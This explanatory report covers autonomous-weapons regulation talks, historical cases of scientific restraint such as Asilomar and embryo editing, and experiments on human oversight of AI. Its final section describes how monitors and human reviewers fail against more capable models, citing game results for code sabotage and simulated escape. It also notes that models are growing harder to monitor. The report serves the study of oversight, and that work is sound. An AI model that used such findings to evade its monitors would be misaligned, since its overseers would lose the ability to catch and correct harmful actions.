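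The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where to release a weapon and how long it may operate, and then leave the individual attacks to the machine. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some types, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive governs how the Pentagon makes decisions about these weapons rather than what it may build, and the Pentagon can rewrite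 it.

International talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the 2021 review conference made no progress because Japan, the United States and others refused to move towards binding rules.

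By September 2026, 76 states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, including 70 members of the convention, more than half of the total, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). An expert group also agreed on a text listing possible elements of an agreement. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that Washington, Moscow and friendly governments had tried to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. If so, they removed the part of the text closest to what most people would understand as human oversight.

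Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, went to the review conference in November hoping for a treaty within a year. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, while China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. China's support may commit it to little, because few armies would want the weapons it would ban. Its 2018 paper defined them so narrowly that they had to be, among other things, impossible to switch off once started.

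The positions of France and Germany are unclear. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists them among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October. After the conference, Antena 3 reported that they, like Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, preferred a non-binding agreement. Both outlets were relaying *The Guardian*, so either the two governments changed their positions or at least one of the reports is wrong.

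The conference ended on 21 November 2026. Its members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding, so a treaty remains possible. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), which blames Russia's opposition for weakening it.

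States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than 12 years without limiting them. These weapons are feasible, and several armies want them. The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. Collingridge's dilemma applies here because rules get harder to agree on as armies come to depend on the weapons.

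In 1995, members of the same convention banned blinding lasers before any army had made much use of them. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept the ones they use to measure distances and guide bombs. Armies would lose far more by giving up autonomy, since a drone that needs no radio link to a pilot keeps working when the enemy jams the signal.

A limit on autonomy would also be unusually difficult to check. Naval attachés could count battleships from the shore, but a drone that needs a person's approval to attack can look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly remove that requirement. An inspector would have to examine the code and then trust the owner not to change it. States could more easily verify related limits, such as a ban on certain types of drone or a duty to record who approved each attack, although armies would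 have to hand over those records.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and write one without the countries that object. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in October 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could probably attract most countries, but at first it would bind mainly those that aren't building the most advanced weapons.

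## Research that scientists and industries held back

Scientists have sometimes stopped their own work before any government made them. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, escaped bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene from person to person. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

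### From a letter to a rulebook

Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria, which copied it. Biologists call DNA joined from different sources recombinant DNA. According to Yi, Morrow's experiment made people both more afraid, because dangerous genes might now cross between species, and more excited, because bacteria might be used to make drugs.

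*A Controversy On Tape* recounts how biologists at a 1973 conference decided to make their worries public. *Trust in Science* describes the letter that Berg and ten colleagues published in July 1974, asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave self-copying DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins. The other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The moratorium was to last until an international meeting could assess the risks. Nobody had the power to enforce it, but no violations are known.

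About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, in February 1975. They let most of the experiments go ahead under containment rules but thought a few should not be done at all. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the rules rested on the principles that researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment and that its strictness should match the estimated risk. The safest work needed little more than good laboratory habits, while the riskiest needed a sealed laboratory with low air pressure, so that any leak would draw air in. Researchers could also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

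The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in December 1978. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how European and American science bodies worked together to loosen the guidelines. The new version suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA work needed no special approval. Scientists had by then done many experiments without causing any known illness, which could mean either that the precautions worked or that there had been little to fear.

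### Self-government or self-interest

*Pathogen Security* presents Asilomar as a model of self-government and says that scientists avoided restrictive laws by acting first. Critics object to this, arguing in Yi's summary that the participants treated a social question as a technical one. They say the participants discussed how to stop bacteria from escaping, but neglected the ethics of altering living things and left out people whom the technology might affect.

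Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg, who was helping to organise Asilomar, knew about it. The university argued that a patent would help it make users follow safety rules. Yi finds little evidence for this in the race to make bacteria produce insulin, which began soon after Asilomar. A team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the rules by using carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. A Harvard team needed stricter containment for human DNA than it had at home, so in 1978 it flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, won the race. It assembled its insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, which put the work under looser rules.

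Scientists faced some outside intervention. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, starting in 1976. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

The seven-month moratorium is better evidence of restraint than the guidelines. Ambitious scientists put off experiments they knew how to do and badly wanted to do, and nobody moved the work abroad. But Berg had asked them only to wait for a meeting, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a technique. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) pairs Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later. The scientists honored the moratorium better than the Soviet Union honored the convention, but the moratorium demanded far less.

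### Flu, edited embryos and mirror bacteria

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both men, announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they later extended to a year. Both teams published their results during the pause, so it delayed further experiments but did not keep the methods from spreading.

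The American government imposed the next pause in October 2014. After accidents with anthrax and flu at its own laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017 under a new system of review. The pause did not bind researchers who had other sources of money, and officials exempted several projects. In 2016 they concluded that it did not cover NIH-funded experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, a decision that critics still dispute. President Trump ordered another funding pause in May 2025.

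Scientists who edit genes followed much the same path as Berg's generation. According to *Trust in Science*, they began with informal talks, published a call to hold back, and then held a large conference in December 2015. The conference declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Children born from edited embryos would pass on any changes, including mistakes, to their descendants.

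In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not publicly raised the alarm. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice.

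Gene-editing tools are cheap and thousands of laboratories have them, so it is less surprising that one scientist broke the norm than that others did not rush to follow him. Weak demand is probably one reason, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by having a clinic test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. But demand may be growing. In 2025, American start-ups raised money to study embryo editing, though the best-funded, Preventive, said it would research safety first.

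Mirror bacteria don't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like gloves, but life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse this. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might not attack it. They advised against making one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe, and urged funders not to support attempts. Some of them had been working towards one, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who dropped her project.

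The group estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Scientists find it hard to agree on a boundary because mirror molecules are useful. A mirror-image drug can last longer in the body, and chemists can make one without a living cell. But a mirror ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins, would help both a drug maker and someone trying to build a whole mirror bacterium. Nobody has yet had to give up a working product, so this restraint has required little sacrifice. That is a good reason to exercise it early, but it also makes the restraint weak evidence of what scientists would do later, when they might have more to give up.

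### Lists of technologies that people did not pursue

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment. He calls the list preliminary and says many entries need much more investigation. He also rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case might transfer to advanced AI, and describes these ratings as subjective. He gives no formal rule for choosing cases, so the total is weak evidence of how often restraint happens.

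In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas proposes a wide range of causes, including fear of harm. He thinks infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons, and he blames conflicts of interest among French officials for the end of the hovertrain, which floated on a cushion of air. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. He sees this variety as a reason for hope because it gives lawyers and politicians more ways to intervene, such as changing how officials see a technology or steering investment towards a different kind of computer hardware. Some of his causes, such as disorganisation, make poor policy tools because a government can hardly plan them.

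AI Impacts instead studied three cases closely. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then chose promising ones.

Scientists held back research on geoengineering, specifically spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the possible global benefit. Scientists avoided even writing about it until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Outdoor experiments remained rare because most climate scientists opposed them and environmental groups campaigned against particular tests. Governments won't use a method without evidence that it is safe, but opponents cite the lack of evidence when they object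 to the experiments that could provide it.

The restraint has weakened a little. In April 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments, which is probably a more serious sign of this weakening.

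AI Impacts compared the use of nuclear power in countries that had access to much the same technology. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italy closed all of its reactors by 1990 after a referendum, and Germany closed its last in 2023. The United States never banned them, but reactors begun there in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, which AI Impacts attributes to safety rules that kept changing and getting stricter. It cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors cost $3.4 billion a year in higher running costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. In the same estimate, avoiding nuclear waste and accidents was worth $0.2 billion a year.

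The third study, AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023), concerns trials in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Ethics boards have approved dozens of these trials, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the first one came only after ordinary trials had shown that several vaccines worked. AI Impacts attributes this caution to the boards' incentives, since they take the blame for a trial that goes wrong but get little credit for one that saves lives.

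AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have delivered vaccines two months sooner and saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion, assuming researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. But AI Impacts also says that preparation takes at least eight months, even when done fast. Researchers who started in January 2020, when scientists identified the virus, would have been ready in September and had results in November, the same month Pfizer and Moderna announced theirs. On that schedule, the boards' caution did not delay the vaccines. AI Impacts also considers skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers directly to sick people, which might have saved six months, but calls this very speculative.

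In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws several lessons from the three studies. Social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have the most influence early, while a field is small. Restricting the use of a technology also slows its development, because engineers learn by building. Nuclear plants, for example, got cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when costs began to rise and construction slowed. A memorable accident, such as Fukushima, can shape opinion for decades.

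Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether the people who held back were really tempted. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone a little, so no company can charge for most of it. An oil company might gain from geoengineering, but only by paying for a benefit that all its competitors would share. A technology worth a trillion dollars to the world may therefore have tempted any one decision-maker much less than that figure suggests.

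### Restraint or a bad product?

Critics of the longer lists say that many of the technologies on them simply cost too much or worked too badly. For example, they dispute Maas's view that early electric cars failed because of buyers' tastes. A kilogram of petrol holds several hundred times as much energy as a kilogram of the lead batteries of the time, so it took a car much further, even after the heavy losses in a petrol engine.

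Batteries seem to have mattered more than buyers' tastes in the electric car's decline. Defenders of the cultural explanation reply that tastes affect technology too, and that companies would have invested more in batteries if more buyers had wanted a quiet car for short trips. This is possible, but Thomas Edison spent much of the 1900s developing a better car battery and still couldn't save the electric car. Electric starters then removed the petrol car's worst inconvenience, the hand crank.

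Other entries have similar problems. Maas says the United States abandoned Project Westford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. But the air force launched the needles in 1963, and they worked. Astronomers objected, but communications satellites soon did the job better, so the objections probably did not end the project. Maas also includes the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme to develop thinking machines. It lost its funding in the early 1990s, but the computers of the time could not have delivered what it promised.

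Even a list of perfect cases would have a selection problem. If eight out of ten successful cases of restraint involved only a few actors, a researcher would still have to check that this was less common among the failures before concluding that small numbers help. Neither Maas nor AI Impacts drew cases at random from all the technologies that people might have restrained, so their work can show that restraint is possible and suggest how it happens, but can't give a success rate.

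Secrecy makes it hard to count the technologies that were held back. A military laboratory that drops a dangerous project leaves few public records, and a company may prefer not to tell shareholders that it turned down a profit, so Maas thinks his list may be too short. Secrecy also hides cheating, which can make such a list too long. In 1985 a researcher could reasonably have listed biological weapons as a success for restraint, although the Soviet Union was running a huge programme to make them.

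### How the strongest cases compare

The table applies the three tests of restraint to the main cases.

| Case | Feasible and wanted? | Did a decision stop it? | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Yes | Yes | Yes, for seven months |
| Making flu spread more easily | Yes | Yes | For one year, then for three years of American funding; work resumed |
| Heritable gene editing | Feasible but unsafe; few people wanted it | Yes, though safety doubts also deterred people | Mostly; three known children |
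| Mirror bacteria | Not yet feasible | Yes | Too early to tell |
| Outdoor geoengineering tests | Yes, on a small scale | Yes | Mostly, with small private releases |
| Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes in Italy since 1990; neighbours kept their reactors |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Doubtful in time to help | Partly | It delayed them |

The strongest example of long-lasting restraint is nuclear power, which Italy and Germany gave up even though France had shown that the technology worked and people wanted the electricity. But these limits apply only within each country, and Italy imports nuclear power from France. The recombinant DNA moratorium was worldwide but brief. Limits that were both international and long-lasting, such as those on edited embryos, mostly concern things that few people were eager to have right away.

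### What restraint had in common, and how far AI shares it

Four features recur in these cases. Few people or organisations could do the work, outsiders could see it, nobody urgently needed the result, and people had substitutes. Hardly any case has all four. Thousands of laboratories can edit an embryo, for instance, whereas few could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. He Jiankui also hid his embryo editing until after the twins' birth. The most common feature is having a substitute. Germany could burn coal, vaccine makers could run ordinary trials, and countries worried about the climate could cut emissions.

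Frontier AI resembles these cases most in the number of developers and the size of their equipment. Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear power to carry over better if powerful AI needs large facilities that are easy to track. Training a frontier model currently requires such facilities. AI Impacts expects the cost of building human-level AI to limit how many organisations can try. Existing models could also substitute for more capable ones for many everyday purposes.

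Neighbours can tell that a company is building a reactor, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. A taboo also works best in a small, young field, and AI already employs a great many people who have built careers on it.

The comparison with AI is weakest on demand. In 2023 Korzekwa noted that the value at stake in geoengineering and vaccines was large compared with annual AI funding of about $100 billion. But according to Tom's Hardware, four American technology companies alone planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in AI. AI developers also expect to keep much of the value they create, whereas a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with others. Restricting what developers may sell might not slow them as it slowed reactor builders, because they can learn a lot by using a model inside the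 company.

The comparison also depends on how the danger grows with the number of plants or AI systems. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will consider two power plants about twice as bad as one, so closing half of them reduces the danger. If the risk from AI works the same way, limits that only some countries adopt would still help. But Korzekwa warns that a single powerful system might endanger the whole world, and in that case even restraint as successful as Italy's would not be enough.

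## Experiments on people checking automated systems

If nobody restrains a machine, people have to keep control of it while it runs. Researchers test how well people do this by giving volunteers an automated adviser that is sometimes wrong and measuring whether they notice its errors.

### What an overseer needs

The framework that Gaube and colleagues published in March 2026 grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It sets three conditions for monitoring a machine. Overseers must get the relevant information in time to use it, notice it among everything else on the screen, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must also be able to act, and there must be an action that would help and whose drawbacks they can accept.

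To be able to act, an overseer needs willingness as well as permission and skill. A hospital might give a radiologist the right to overrule an AI tool, then reward her for the number of scans she clears each day. Gaube and colleagues warn that such productivity targets encourage people to accept a machine's output quickly. When they tried the framework on a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the checking to the other.

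In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) sort the requirements for good oversight into what overseers can know, what they can change, whether they can stay attentive, and what motivates them. They add that a person who approves every output out of habit provides no oversight, even if the machine cannot act without that person's approval.

How demanding these conditions are depends on the overseer's task. The easiest task is to take over when the machine breaks down or reaches its limits. It is harder to spot a wrong output from a machine that seems to be working. It is harder still to correct the machine's errors without adding new ones, so that the person and the machine together do better than either alone.

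### Risk scores and skin cancer

Some American courts use computer-generated risk scores to help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, to predict whether real defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score. Their pay rewarded honest predictions, whether or not they saw a score.

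Participants who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone. They also couldn't judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were. Green and Chen found that the score led people to raise their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. A court that relies on a person to correct an unfair formula may therefore end up with a less fair result.

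In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) studied how people using risk assessment tools weigh risk against other aims, such as a defendant's freedom. According to GovTech, a trade publication, participants who used the tools gave more weight to risk and did not seem to realise it. A court could therefore become stricter without any judge or legislator deciding that it should. The effect on judges may be smaller, because they hear lawyers argue and see many more cases than these volunteers did.

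In a 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues showed images of skin lesions to 302 people, most of them doctors. Their accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77 per cent when they could see an AI system's estimate of how likely each diagnosis was. The researchers then altered some estimates to favour a wrong diagnosis. The altered estimates misled participants at every level of experience, including specialists, and they did worse than they had without help.

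The doctors listened to the advice, so they did better when it was good and worse when it was bad. Because the researchers planted the errors, the study can't show how often a hospital's AI would mislead doctors. But it suggests that doctors who regularly benefit from an AI tool can't be relied on to catch its failures.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice, as these doctors did, and to overlook problems that the system fails to point out. The report says the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

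### When a person and an AI decide together

The most comprehensive earlier study is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and combines their 370 separate results. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well they performed together.

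On average, people and automated systems together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was small, with a Hedges' g of 0.23. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The gain over people alone was medium to large, at 0.64.

The average hides a sharp division, which two tasks from a single experiment illustrate:

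| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People were better than the AI at identifying birds, and the two together did better than either alone. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews, and the two together did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across all their experiments, with a gain of 0.46 where people were better and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

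This is a problem for human oversight of machines built to outperform people, and it supports Bainbridge's doubts about asking operators to check such machines. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, two popular remedies, made no significant difference on average.

However, an overseer who lowers a system's accuracy from 73 to 69 per cent might still be worth employing if he prevents its one disastrous mistake. A meta-analysis of average performance would not reveal this benefit. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and about 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of options. Combining people and AI seemed to help in tasks such as writing or drawing, although there were too few results to be sure.

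### Newer studies

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can check a chatbot on subjects they know little about. They gave 192 people four questions each, one on medicine, two on law and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first guessed alone, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and gave a final answer. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

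Participants got 55 per cent right alone and 71 per cent after talking to the chatbot. If they had copied its original answers, they would have got 75 per cent.

Their record on the chatbot's errors is more revealing. The chatbot was wrong on 192 questions, one for each participant, and participants got 72 of these right. In 40 cases, about 21 per cent of the 192, they caught the error by drawing out contradictions in what the chatbot told them or by working out the answer from several replies. In another 20, the chatbot gave them the right answer during the conversation, after getting it wrong in the researchers' earlier test. The rest were luck or slips. Participants had a median of roughly seven minutes per question and instructions on how to cross-examine a chatbot.

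Half the participants first read arguments that an AI had written for both answers. The arguments helped them when the chatbot was wrong but did not improve their overall accuracy, apparently because they also trusted the chatbot less when it was right. In a second experiment, participants used the internet to check long answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. They became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

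A 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, because people using a chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They think many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. This approach works only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

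These newer experiments used models from 2023, and today's models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. The overseer's job may not be any easier, though, because people have even more reason to copy a model that is nearly always right, and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

A more hopeful objection is that many experiments test the wrong people. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing a task that fitted their work. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that did find bias among experts on realistic tasks.

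The survey usefully qualifies Green and Chen's results, but it is small and does not account for the skin cancer study, in which bad advice misled even specialists doing a familiar task. Real responsibility and relevant knowledge probably reduce automation bias but do not eliminate it.

Explanations may also help with some goals more than others. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports that fairness explanations made decisions fairer. This is compatible with the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that explanations do not improve performance, since a decision can become fairer without becoming more accurate. The parole experiment measures automation bias by how often people agree with the AI. This measure is crude because someone who agrees with good advice after checking it carefully gets the same score as someone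 who agrees without checking.

### The arithmetic of review

Even a skilled and motivated reviewer has trouble when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 actions by an AI agent, 10 of which are harmful. She catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
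| Total | 57.5 | 942.5 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of her 57.5 flags, or about 14 per cent, are right. If each flag stops the agent while somebody investigates, most stops are unnecessary, and her employer may press her to flag less. If she wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless actions instead of 5, about 45 per cent of her flags would be right.

Now suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, the same share as before, and she still has time to check only 1,000. If she picks them at random, her sample will contain about 10 harmful actions, and she will catch about 8. Her catch rate across all the harmful actions has fallen from 80 per cent to 8 per cent, although she still catches 80 per cent of the ones she checks.

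Checking 1,000 actions at seven minutes each, about the time Recchia's participants spent on a question, takes 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

She can catch more by choosing which actions to check instead of sampling at random. If 50 of the 100 harmful actions were among the 1,000 that involved payments or deleted files, and she checked those 1,000, she would catch 40. But someone would have to know in advance which kinds of actions were most likely to be harmful, and the other 50 harmful actions would go unchecked.

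### Using AI to check AI

One remedy is to have another AI do some of the reviewing. But if the most capable model might be the one causing the harm, people need a way to check it with less capable but more trustworthy models. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge may be unable to find the flaw in an argument, but can perhaps recognise it when the other side points it out. This works only if the truth is easier to argue for convincingly than a falsehood.

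Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who judged debates about a story they hadn't read answered 88 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help. But the debaters had read the story, so the judges lacked information more than ability. Judges who can follow a quotation from a story might still be unable to follow an argument in advanced mathematics.

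In critique, a simpler method, a model lists the faults in an answer and a person decides whether they are real. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that such lists helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. The model can also list faults that don't exist, so the person still needs to understand the subject well enough to reject them.

Monitoring deals most directly with the problem of volume. A monitoring model reads everything an agent does and passes suspicious actions to a human reviewer. If the model has the same error rates as the reviewer, it would pass on 80 harmful and 495 harmless actions out of 10,000. If the reviewer still catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions it passes on, she would catch 64 of the original 100 instead of 8, and read 575 actions instead of 1,000.

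The result depends on the monitor's catch rate, which may be much lower against a more capable system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much lower in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side, the guard, tries to stop or expose the other. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven.

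From the results, they estimated how often a guard would succeed against an opponent 400 points higher in general capability:

| Game | Guard's estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Inspecting computer code for sabotage | 10.0% |
| Preventing a simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Guards who played the other games at random would almost never win, so a success rate of 10 per cent reflects some skill, but it is too low to rely on. Engels and colleagues estimate that success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

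A more capable model is not always a harder opponent. In the debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In code inspection, additional capability helped the saboteur more than the inspector. People who design oversight may therefore benefit from looking for tasks that favour the overseer.

A chain of models might bridge a wide gap. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of four checks that each work 90 per cent of the time works only 66 per cent of the time. That is still much better than a single check that works 10 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues calculate that longer chains help when the task favours the guard, but that one step is best when it favours the opponent. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps.

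Risk also accumulates over repeated rounds of oversight. If each round carries a 1 per cent risk of an irreversible failure, the chance of having avoided one falls below half after 69 rounds.

These numbers are best read as a warning about the direction of the effect, not as forecasts. The models were playing roles assigned by the researchers, and the general capability scores came from people voting for the chatbot answer they preferred. Engels and colleagues also tested only single checks and calculated the results for chains of checks. Still, these results, the reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues, and the performance losses Vaccaro and colleagues found where AI was the better performer together suggest that checking gets harder as the overseer falls behind the system being checked.

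AI developers also report that their models are becoming harder to monitor. A monitor that caught only 10 per cent of harmful actions would send the reviewer 10 of the 100 in the earlier example, and she would catch 8. She would do no better than when she picked 1,000 actions at random, though she would have about half as much to read.

### Long shifts, real stakes and rare errors

Participants in Recchia's first experiment spent a median of 29 minutes on the main task, while a professional overseer may do the job for years. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors at a German university for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and give feedback on the assistant's behavior.

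This was action research, in which researchers study a workplace while helping to change it. The study had no comparison group, and eight tutors are too few for statistical tests. The researchers used meetings, workshops and questionnaires to study how the tutors experienced the work. They did not study how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They were unsure how the assistant was meant to behave, and one noticed making opposite judgements in different chats. Above all, they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. In week nine, the researchers gave them a new interface that let them choose conversations by length, share interesting ones with each other and write to students. The tutors liked having more choice and contact with colleagues, and most rated their sense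 of mastery higher afterwards, but they still doubted that their work mattered.

The researchers used the feedback to change the assistant only once, partly because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first. This limits how far the findings apply to other workplaces, but the study illustrates how the conditions for oversight depend on each other. The tutors could read the conversations and knew the statistics, but without a clear goal they found it hard to judge the assistant's behaviour. They also lost some of their motivation to watch the assistant because they could barely affect it, a problem that a better screen could not fix.

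The number of conversations was a problem even here. If every student had one a week and no two tutors reviewed the same one, the minimum of 40 reviews would cover only about a quarter of them.

High stakes are harder to reproduce in an experiment than boredom. The chance of a £6 bonus made no significant difference to how well Recchia's participants did, but £6 matters far less than a medical licence or a patient's life. Real responsibility could make people more careful, or it could make them defer to the machine if they expect more blame for overruling it wrongly than for following it. Experimenters cannot ethically test this by letting participants cause serious harm.

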